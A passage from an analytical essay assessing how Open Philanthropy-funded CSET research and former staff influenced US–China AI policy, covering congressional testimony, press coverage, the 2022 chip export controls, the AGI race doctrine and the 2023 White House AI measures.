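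James Talent, a former senator who had played the defence secretary in Clade X, asked whether Ding's evidence meant that nobody needed to worry about Chinese weapons research, or whether he was "just noting one particular metric". Ding replied that AI was obviously a big deal for the military. He wanted officials to know where the United States stood because that could affect whether they acted hastily or deliberately. Talent then asked the witnesses to speak up if they thought there was no need to worry about Beijing taking American technology, and none did.

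Commissioner Michael Wessel feared that the risk was "even greater than has been defined" and asked about the theft of data. Toner agreed that this was critical and said the United States could hardly invest too much in defensive cybersecurity. She added that the country might be able to get inside any AI systems its rivals fielded. This was reasonable advice for a country worried about its security, but someone who mainly feared an unintended war might have hesitated to give it.

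Lee noticed that the witnesses differed, describing Ding and Toner as "a little bit more sanguine", and asked how Americans would recognise the moment to become more concerned. Toner replied that there might be no such moment, because AI was more like the next wave of improvements in software. Kania warned that the American and Chinese militaries both tended to overestimate each other, which at worst could drive an arms race.

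The commissioners mostly treated the sceptical evidence as a comment on timing, but they did take in one part of the message. Lee said the United States had long invested too little in research and could correct that without worrying about what China was doing.

CSET had also given the commissioners a reason to hear its evidence as advice on how to compete. In its summary of the hearing, *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, CSET said that Toner had made recommendations on immigration and technical standards "to improve U.S. competitiveness in AI". Her proposals would have made sense without a race, but CSET chose to mention competitiveness as their purpose.

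### What newspapers kept and left out

The press did cover sceptical research. Air Force Times (2019) reported on the hearing and quoted Ding's remark that people had "hyped" China as an AI superpower. Journalists also covered CSET's spending estimate. The South China Morning Post noted that CSET had low to moderate confidence in the estimate and moderate to high confidence in ruling out larger ones. MIT Technology Review, in a passage that CSET reproduced, wrote that the researchers had "high confidence" that Chinese spending was nowhere near existing claims. This slightly overstated the researchers' confidence, which shows that press coverage can drop qualifications from reassuring findings too.

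The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) presented Acharya and Arnold's estimate as evidence that China spent much less than the United States on military AI. They had not analysed American spending in any depth, and military research was the least certain part of their estimate. The writer then dismissed the comparison on the grounds that all AI is military AI. Anyone who believes that can accept a low estimate of China's military AI budget and be no less worried.

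Axios introduced the doctorates study in more alarming terms. *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021) said near the top that the gap "could undermine U.S. long-term economic and national security". The quotation was accurate, so both the warning and the numbers came from CSET. Another account, which CSET posted on its website, explained that counting degrees does not necessarily measure their quality. It added that most of the recent growth had come at China's better universities, which made the findings more worrying.

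Coverage of *Harnessed Lightning* was less accurate. The South China Morning Post said that China's military could be spending "as much or even more" than America's on AI. It reported the range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion without explaining that the lower figure was a minimum for purchases and the upper one a maximum for research. It also reversed a finding, saying that only 22 of the 273 Chinese suppliers in CSET's data were free of restrictions, when CSET had found that only 8% (about 22) were named in American export controls or sanctions.

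CSET kept the article's emphasis when publicising it. In a news item, it said the study showed that the Chinese military "could be investing more" than the United States, although Fedasiuk and his colleagues had written that the two were probably investing about the same amount.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, concluded that China was moving quickly to make AI integral to its military. Its headline referred to "extraordinary progress", a phrase from the study's own summary, which also said that AI made up a small fraction of military purchases. Both statements could be true, but the first made a better headline. Researchers who want readers to remember a qualification may need to put it in the same sentence as the claim.

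### Beijing reads the research

Chinese officials also took an interest. In March 2023 China's internet regulator told data providers to restrict foreign access to sensitive information. Bloomberg, relaying a Wall Street Journal report that cited people with knowledge of the matter, said that work by American think tanks, including CSET and CNAS, had helped prompt the restrictions. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET brief that had reportedly caught Beijing's attention, used thousands of purchasing records to study how China's military obtained American-designed AI chips and described ways for the US government to cut off the supply.

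*China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) reported that foreign researchers had trouble renewing subscriptions to Wind (economic data), QiChaCha (company data), and CNKI (an academic database). Among the other materials that had become harder to get, investingLive listed procurement documents, the kind of document that had made *Harnessed Lightning* possible.

The evidence that think tanks caused the restrictions is second-hand. CSET's spokeswoman, Lynne Weil, told Bloomberg that the centre did not know what had triggered them. In a separate statement, CSET called the disruption "dismaying" but said it would continue its work. China was also tightening its espionage law and investigating foreign consultancies at the time, so it might have limited access regardless of CSET's work. Later cuts went far beyond military technology. *How Bad Is China's Economy* (Feng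 and Douglas, 2025) reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, including figures on cremations and soy sauce production.

If the report was right, research meant to inform Americans gave China a reason to become more secretive. Scharre (2023) regretted this in *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction*, saying that openness helps the two countries understand each other and manage the risks of competition. He argued in a later CNAS article, *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), that the restrictions made both countries less safe. Scharre had a stake in the issue because his think tank had lost access to data, but Fudenberg and Koh's model supports him, since hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder.

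China could answer that a government has good reason to stop publishing its purchasing records once foreigners use them to recommend export controls. *Silicon Twist* combined a measurement of China with a proposal to weaken the country. Researchers who want a rival to stay open might do better to keep measurement and such proposals separate, though a think tank whose purpose is to advise its own government could not always do so.

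The research continued despite the restrictions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which CSET published that September, covers how China's armed forces use civilian AI.

### An effect that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these studies changed what American or Chinese officials believed. The transcript records what commissioners asked on one morning, and newspaper articles show what journalists printed, but neither shows what officials would have thought without the research.

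An experiment could help answer the question. Researchers could ask congressional staff and defence officials to estimate China's AI spending, then randomly assign each of them a text to read. Some would read CSET's 2019 estimate and others its 2021 procurement findings, with or without the qualifications, while a control group would read about something else. Everyone would then estimate Chinese spending again and say whether they would shorten the testing of a new military AI system to field it sooner. The testing question matters because a reader might accept a lower estimate of China's strength and still want to hurry, as Talent's and Wessel's questions suggest.

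The effect of CSET's December 2019 correction would be harder to measure. A researcher could count how often members of Congress and officials cited Chinese spending figures in the tens of billions before and after it, and compare this with how often they cited claims about China that CSET had not examined. If only the spending figures were cited less often afterward, that would suggest the correction had worked. Chinese officials are much less likely to answer foreigners' surveys, and their published writing on American AI is now harder for outsiders to obtain.

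## The charge that the framing fed a US–China race narrative

Critics say that by funding AI policy work written in the language of national security, Open Philanthropy helped convince Washington that the United States and China were racing to build advanced AI. This would be much more serious than newspapers' exaggeration of some of CSET's findings about China. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared arms races, so if the critics are right, its money helped bring about a danger it had hoped to reduce.

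### Competition, arms races and races

In September 2025 Toner, by then CSET's interim director, told Wiblin that she was "perfectly happy" to say the United States was competing with China on AI. She objected to calling it a race, because a race has a finish line and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. Car manufacturers, by contrast, compete for decades without anyone winning permanently. An arms race, in which each state builds weapons because the other does, can also go on indefinitely, as one did for most of the Cold War.

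Whether the rivalry is called a race or a competition affects how much caution seems reasonable. Suppose an American company is two months ahead of a Chinese one and wants three months to test a new model. In a long competition, the tests put it a month behind, and it can catch up with its next product. But if whoever releases this model first wins for good, the company can never make up that month, and a government that believed this might tell it to skip the tests.

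Toner said that people who believe in a finish line usually place it at the point where AI can improve itself. She thought it was unclear whether AI would develop that way, and risky to make decisions as if it obviously would.

The charge against the funder combines three claims:

- National-security language made rivalry with China the normal way to discuss AI in Washington.
- CSET's research and former staff shaped the controls that the United States placed on chip exports to China in October 2022.
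- Concern about AGI merged with the rivalry to produce a doctrine that whichever country gets there first will gain lasting dominance.

### How rivalry became the normal way to discuss AI

Researchers were worried about talk of an AI race before CSET existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it would make rivals feel insecure and discourage careful discussion of how to govern the technology. They warned that a real race would give competitors reason to neglect safety and might lead to conflict, and that a winner could hold dangerous power over everyone else.

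Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which quotes him, adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

He and three co-authors traced the story's history in a paper, evidently *When the chips are down*. One co-author, Yi-Ling Liu, drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in Transformer. The article criticises Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist.

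Liu mostly blames companies. The article cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Years later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in a list of policy requests to the Trump administration, and even cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

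CSET could still share the blame for the race narrative. Officials can discount a warning about China from a company that wants a contract, but they had less reason to discount CSET, which had no product to sell and published many studies of Chinese laboratories, doctorates and military purchases. Even its reassuring studies implied that officials ought to be measuring China's strength.

CSET's staff argued against the idea of an arms race from the start. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, Kania called it a "really wrong and misleading framing" for a technology with so many civilian uses. When people asked her who was winning, she asked them what they meant by "who" and "winning". In Toner's account, the Obama administration published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016, and China decided that it should have a strategy too. By the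 time Americans noticed the Chinese plan, which came out in 2017, their own government had changed hands, and they panicked that China had a strategy and the United States did not. Toner found this "a little bit farcical".

She also said that American defence planners would have been interested in Chinese AI even without think tanks, because they had recently stopped treating terrorism as the main threat and turned to China and Russia.

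This reply is more convincing about races than about rivalry. In the same conversation, Kania said that the United States had "really not recognized the competitive challenge". She and Toner wanted officials to think about competition more accurately, but did not suggest that they focus on something else. In their review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks conclude that securitisation largely drives that narrative, because officials and policy commentators treat AI as vital to national security. A national-security think tank can correct many errors about China without questioning that assumption.

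Appeals to the race with China have hurt people who want AI regulated. In 2024 Californians could read on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that she wanted to win against China, and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". The funder favoured some of the laws that such arguments threaten. Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53, a later California bill on AI safety, among the work they found valuable.

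### The chip controls of October 2022

Before 2022 the United States had mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. The October 2022 controls limited all of China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls them a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. CSET had begun studying that computing power in 2019 and had identified chipmaking equipment as the best target for controls. By 2022 several people from CSET had worked in the White House. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to a group including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

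Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) made the boldest claim about these connections, that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. It argued that White House officials who could decide what the controls covered had earlier written, as CSET members and alumni, about using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. Their writing is good evidence that they favoured such a policy, but it does not show that CSET directed the controls, since people often join a think tank because they already agree with it.

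Paul Triolo, who had played down the importance of China's 2017 targets, made a more detailed case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He called CSET an early driver of the idea that "choke point" technologies could be used to slow China down, and said its former staff had heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In his account, people first proposed controlling computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and in 2021 and 2022 the target narrowed to China. He thought the policy's designers had consulted too few people who understood China or the chip industry. He put the cost to companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and blamed the controls for Chinese retaliation over rare earths and for blocking international work on AI safety.

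Toner defended part of the policy. In the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, she said that CSET's research had concentrated on chipmaking equipment rather than chips. She argued that an export control works only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Banning the export of light bulbs would achieve nothing because many countries make them, whereas a single Dutch company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Without these machines, China would struggle to build its own chip industry and would keep depending on American chips. Toner regretted that the government had since enforced the equipment controls poorly while everybody argued about chips.

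Her distinction matters because the two kinds of control can work against each other. The equipment controls were meant to keep China buying American chips, but the chip controls stopped it from buying the best ones, giving it another reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the limits on AI chips were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The distinction does not completely clear CSET, because its brief *Silicon Twist* had described ways to cut off the supply of the chips themselves.

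Wiblin was surprised when Toner said that the equipment controls had not antagonised China much. She replied that Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to deny them technology, and that the first Trump administration's actions against ZTE and Huawei had confirmed it. China's initial response to the 2022 controls was also mild. She acknowledged that the chip controls had made relations somewhat worse. Her account is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the controls ruined a good relationship, but confirming the Chinese government's fears could still have made it more hostile.

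Some effective altruists remember CSET in its early years as strongly opposed to escalation with China, and CSET's low estimate of Chinese spending supports that recollection. One of them conceded that the work on export controls was more ambiguous, although it held China back without directly speeding up American AI. Another considered the controls a central example of hawkishness.

Toner's most damaging remark was that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the controls, partly because "China bad" was one of the few things American politicians could agree on. Officials first said they wanted to prevent military uses and human-rights abuses. But a drone needs a small chip, not a large data-centre chip, and facial recognition does not need a huge cluster of computers. Officials then said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which Toner thought made more sense.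 By 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was defining victory as a larger share of the chip market, so selling chips to China counted as winning.

This confusion makes it hard to believe that one think tank directed the policy. It also supports the milder criticism that CSET's analysis helped both the people who wanted time for safety and the people who wanted to hurt China, and that the funder could not ensure that its own reason would prevail.

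### The doctrine that the first to AGI wins

Concern about AGI gave the US–China rivalry a finish line it had lacked. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead so large that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. Triolo notes that Bostrom raised the idea when discussing whether AI development should be open or closed, not great-power rivalry.

A simple calculation shows why self-improving AI might create such a lead. If two countries follow the same path six months apart and AI capability doubles every year, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. But if AI speeds up its own development, so that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, the leader would approach the end of the series after 24 months, when its rival had completed only two doublings. No real technology could continue like this without limit,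 but six months might be enough to put the leader far out of reach.

According to Liu, this idea spread among American policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who wrote in January 2025 that senior Biden officials had said in private that every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly, restrict its rivals' supply of chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. As Triolo points out, Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

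Someone who fears catastrophe can have good reasons to accept the doctrine. The race may have a finish line whether or not people acknowledge it. A country with a comfortable lead could pause to make its systems safe, and many people would prefer that country to be a democracy.

Triolo's main objection is that the doctrine makes war more likely. If either government believed the other was about to gain permanent dominance, it would have a reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. China might also act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. Open Philanthropy had warned of very similar "use it or lose it" attacks when it explained its first grant to CSET.

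Critics also doubt that a lead would be decisive. The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and an article from the Lowy Institute predicts that Chinese laboratories will also follow American ones closely to superintelligence. Toner told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models, in which case even a long lead might disappear overnight.

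There is also little sign that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore" paths to general AI. A secret programme would not appear in either document, but Liu also notes that the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national effort would probably require. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

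CSET played a small part in spreading this doctrine, mainly by warning in 2022 that China might develop advanced AI first. Anthropic, RAND and former OpenAI employees did much more to popularise it. CSET has been criticised for not telling officials about AGI sooner, but an early warning might have convinced officials who already saw China as the main problem that they had to build AGI first. A think tank openly devoted to catastrophic risk could have caused the same reaction.

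### The order of events

Dates cannot prove who influenced whom, but they can rule some explanations out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China publishes its AI plan |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg uses Chinese competition as an argument against regulation |
| January 2019 | CSET opens |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI calls for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
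| October 2022 | The Biden administration announces the chip controls |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
| Later in 2025 | The administration treats worldwide sales of American AI technology as the way to win |

Talk of a US–China race was well under way when CSET opened, so CSET cannot have started it. Companies and defence contractors already found it useful. The talk also did not depend on the policies that CSET's alumni helped to write. After January 2025 the Trump administration kept the language of a race but used it to justify deregulation and exports. Because politicians can use the same story to justify opposite policies, it would probably have spread widely without any particular think tank.

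The controls came late enough for CSET to have influenced them. CSET's research may have reached the government partly through the commission's 2021 report, since Matheny was a commissioner while he was running CSET. The report may therefore not be an independent source for the same idea, even though the commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and many of its members came from industry.

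The controls were also issued the month before ChatGPT was released. If fear of AGI influenced them, it would have had to come from people who had taken the possibility seriously for years. Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford, was one of the few such people near the White House. This fits the critics' account, but the evidence is circumstantial, because officials worried about ordinary military competition also had reasons to restrict chips.

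### What would have happened without the funding?

Without its main funder, CSET would have been much smaller or not existed at all. American politicians would still have talked about a race, because China's plan, the Pentagon's change of priorities and the companies' lobbying did not depend on CSET. But they would have heard less from people who thought this talk was exaggerated. CSET's spending estimate and Toner's testimony might never have appeared, so on this point the funding may have done some good.

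Without CSET's research, the United States would probably still have restricted technology exports to China in some form, since the first Trump administration had already begun to. But the details could have been quite different. Few people in Washington understood the chip supply chain in 2019, and officials might have gone on punishing one company at a time, or acted a year or two later. Chhabra and Buchanan might have reached the White House by another route, with less evidence to support them. CSET therefore probably had a substantial effect on how and when the controls came about, and a smaller effect on whether there were any.

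Historians could test Toner's account when the government releases its records. They could list each provision of the controls, note whether CSET proposed it first, and check which studies officials cited in their drafts. If the provisions on equipment came from CSET's reports and those on chips came from elsewhere, her account would look much stronger.

The funder's influence on the doctrine of decisive advantage is harder to estimate because its money went to so many of the people involved. It funded CSET and RAND, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI. But the companies had raised far more from investors by the time the doctrine became popular. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the only real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Those companies would have raced without a philanthropist's money, and they would still have had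 China as a convenient reason to go faster.

### The funder's warning of 2019 and its statement of 2025

In 2019, Open Philanthropy complained that security officials were too focused on technological superiority. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important" for democracies to "maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries".

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Like Danzig, a funder can accept the case for staying ahead and still want the leading country to be careful. Berger and Oehlsen mentioned the advantage in one sentence of an essay mostly about safety, in which they worried that AI could lead to "inadvertent escalation" in a crisis. They also valued research on international coordination.

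By 2025 AI had become far more capable, and the funder worried that authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. An advantage for democracies could reduce that danger.

Still, the emphasis changed. The 2025 essay does not repeat the warning about superiority, although many more officials were pursuing superiority by then. It also does not explain what the advantage is for, how large it should be, or when a democracy should give some of it up to make a system safer or reach an agreement with China. A reader who simply wants to beat China can therefore agree with all of it. The essay's examples of good safety policy include the bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose sponsors evidently thought safety requirements would win more support if presented as a way to keep the US dominant.

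Companies can use this language too. When OpenAI announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, it described the project as "rooted in democratic values". Toner pointed out that the country bans political parties and scores 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of democracy. She also rejected the companies' argument that China would supply the chips if the United States did not, saying that China could not make enough of them.

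### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Critics predicted that talk of a race would make cooperation impossible. Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy had blocked an international system for AI safety and would continue to. That September, Toner said that the two governments were "barely talking at all", but she gave other reasons. Officials on both sides disagreed about whether AGI was possible or dangerous. China knew that the Americans were keener to talk, and suspended meetings to extract concessions. American diplomats remembered that Xi Jinping had promised President Obama in 2015 to stop stealing companies' secrets, and that the thefts had resumed within months. China sent experts on America to the two governments' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, where the American delegates were experts on the technology.

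Relations have improved since then. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November the governments were preparing a dialogue on "superintelligence" in which they would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

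These agreements show that Triolo's forecast was too pessimistic, and they closely resemble what Danzig recommended in 2018. The politicians who made them still talk about winning. In an earlier post, Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the détente.

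The critics could answer that the agreements are modest and late. A rule that keeps humans involved does not slow the development of more powerful AI, and Danzig had little faith in such rules. Nobody can tell whether the two countries would have agreed sooner, or on more, if Americans had talked about AI differently over the previous nine years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

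## What credibility and access the framing bought

The national-security framing may have fed talk of a race, but it also brought people who worried about advanced AI closer to government. Two years after CSET opened, some of its staff were working in the White House, and by 2023 congressional committees regularly invited its experts to testify. Defenders of the funding can fairly call this access, but the word covers four different things:

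- Being read: officials cite an institution's work or subscribe to it.
- Being asked: officials invite its staff to brief them or to testify.
- Being hired: its staff take jobs in government.
- Changing a decision: the government does something it would not otherwise have done, or does it differently.

Policy work could reduce the risks that worried Open Philanthropy only by changing decisions, but think tanks mostly publish evidence of readership and invitations, because they can count those.

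### Readers and invitations

By August 2021, the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and other bodies had cited CSET's research. According to CSET (2023), its newsletter later passed 11,000 subscribers. In May 2023, a federal advisory committee on AI cited CSET heavily and highlighted its recommendations on immigration, and a White House research plan drew on its work on prize competitions. Officials were evidently reading CSET, but the examples it chose to publicise were about attracting talent and encouraging invention, and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

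CSET, which had 63 full-time staff in 2023, also reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" that year. These were 300 briefings, 8 testimonies and 300 media interviews or quotations, so the total exceeds 600 only if journalists count as decision-makers. The briefings alone averaged more than one per working day.

The testimonies ranged from China's education system to North Korea's illicit IT business. Murdick, CSET's director, spoke most directly about the risks of AI. He appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 June alongside Matheny, who by then ran RAND (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Murdick and RAND's Jeff Alstott were two of the three witnesses listed for a Senate hearing on 19 September (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

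Open Philanthropy had been funding RAND since April 2023, so Murdick and Alstott were not as independent as senators who heard them agree might have thought. It gave one gift of $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion and another of $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy was following Matheny, whom it trusted, from one institution to the next. It wrote in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) that his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it.

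### Jobs in the White House

Three people from CSET took White House posts in 2021. Matheny worked there from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), and became head of RAND the next month. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, joined the National Security Council staff. He coordinated American strategy for technology competition with China until 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, stayed throughout the Biden administration and became its special adviser on AI in June 2023.

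The Biden administration might well have hired Chhabra and Matheny even if CSET had never existed. Chhabra had served on the National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2017, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*, and had written speeches for a defence secretary before that. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official.

Buchanan's case is better evidence. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny brought him in from Georgetown under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university monthly. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. His appointment suggests that one well-connected colleague can help a researcher gain access more than a long list of citations can.

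CSET may have given Chhabra expertise more than contacts. His earlier jobs were in general strategy and speechwriting, but after CSET he led policy on export controls, including the chip controls of 2022. Tantum Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and the White House, said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, that a few years earlier most think tanks writing about AI had not understood the semiconductor supply chain in any depth, and that CSET had done "a bunch of great work" on it. Collins admitted to some bias, since he had been affiliated with CSET.

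### The White House measures of 2023

The White House took two main steps on advanced AI in 2023. On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), they agreed to test their systems, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. On 30 October Biden signed a long executive order. It required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the government about their training and hand over the results of safety tests.

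Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when it took both steps, and he mentioned both in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024) when asked about his first year in the post. His part in them is well documented, but not which provisions exist because of him. That Chhabra also had a part is only a reasonable inference from his position.

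RAND's role is better documented, although much of the evidence comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz. His letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), collects the public statements about that role. Matheny had said RAND helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section on the safety of powerful models. RAND has also said Matheny himself had no role in writing the order.

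Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made at the September hearing. The match shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but not which influenced the other. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and if RAND staff were already helping to draft it, he may have been recommending what he knew it contained.

CSET's claims about its own influence vary in strength. In February 2023 it published a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies, and it later wrote that Biden's August order restricting such investment reflected some of the same policies. The study came out early enough to have influenced the order. But the "related CSET work" listed beside the companies' voluntary commitments in CSET's *Summer of AI Action* (2023) is a blog post from the day the commitments were announced, so it cannot have affected them.

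### The dangers they raised

Matheny used his access to warn about catastrophe, mainly from people deliberately misusing AI. On 28 February 2023 he spoke to the House intelligence committee about synthetic biology and AI, which RAND (2023) called two significant threats to national security. Eight days later he testified to a Senate committee. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) wrote that the United States was unprepared for people to use AI to develop new cyber weapons, disinformation attacks and advanced biological weapons. He wanted more spending on biodefense because AI might help someone design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He also suggested tracking where the most powerful computing hardware went and what its owners did with it. In April, according to RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told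 senators that new cyber weapons and bioweapons were what kept him up at night.

An engineered pandemic could easily be a global catastrophe in Open Philanthropy's sense. Matheny's testimony is therefore the best evidence for the premise that a trusted insider would raise the larger risks when they became pressing. He raised them before that spring's public warnings. But he headed RAND by then, not CSET, and ChatGPT had made AI a subject that committees wanted to hear about three months earlier.

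He said much less about people losing control of AI. He came closest in his March testimony, when he proposed that federal contracts require measures to stop AI systems from "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries".

Collins's explanation to Wiblin and Harris fits this difference. Many people in government had worried about biological and cyber attacks for years, so AI made their existing work more urgent. He thought that officials whose work reduced existential risk would often not describe it that way. Loss of control did not fit into an existing area of government work in the same way, and Collins said that no single body was clearly coordinating AI policy as a whole.

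He also suggested translating AI safety for an official who cares about competing with China by presenting leadership in it as a source of national prestige. He said this would get more attention if one was willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit".

In 2023, CSET used some of its access to address risks from frontier AI. It briefed the White House science office on how people might use language models for disinformation, and in July it held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the dangers of the most advanced systems. It also paid for technical research on whether increasingly general AI would work as intended. But in December, CSET's Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

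### The open route

The Future of Life Institute stated its concerns directly, without recasting them for security officials. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and many AI researchers, that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In the letter, the institute asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others.

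| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Matheny warns the House intelligence committee about AI and synthetic biology |
| 8 March | Matheny suggests tracking AI hardware |
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause |
| 19 April | Senators discuss the pause at a hearing with Matheny |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI tells senators he supports licensing |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
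| 7 June | Britain announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | The White House announces the companies' commitments |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |

Politicians noticed the letter within weeks, though not always favourably. At the April hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said "the greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead". TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S* reported that Matheny doubted anyone would know how to use a pause well. Britain announced its summit eight days after the statement on extinction, but its government was already talking to AI companies about safety, so the statement was at most one reason for the summit.

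The same warnings would probably have achieved much less before ChatGPT. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had been writing publicly about extinction for years, and no senator had felt a need to answer them. CSET thought ChatGPT had "spurred explosive interest" among policymakers. The signatories also mattered, because an official could dismiss a philosopher's warning about extinction more easily than one from the people building the technology. So the open route also relied on credentials, but they came from science and industry rather than from years of work in the Pentagon.

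People already trusted in Washington may have turned the alarm into proposals that politicians could act on. Matheny and Rounds both rejected a pause at the hearing, where Matheny proposed that companies report large computing clusters and any models above a certain size. Someone who feared losing to China could accept this, and the October order included a similar requirement. This is the clearest case of an insider offering politicians a measure they could adopt when they disliked what the campaigners wanted.

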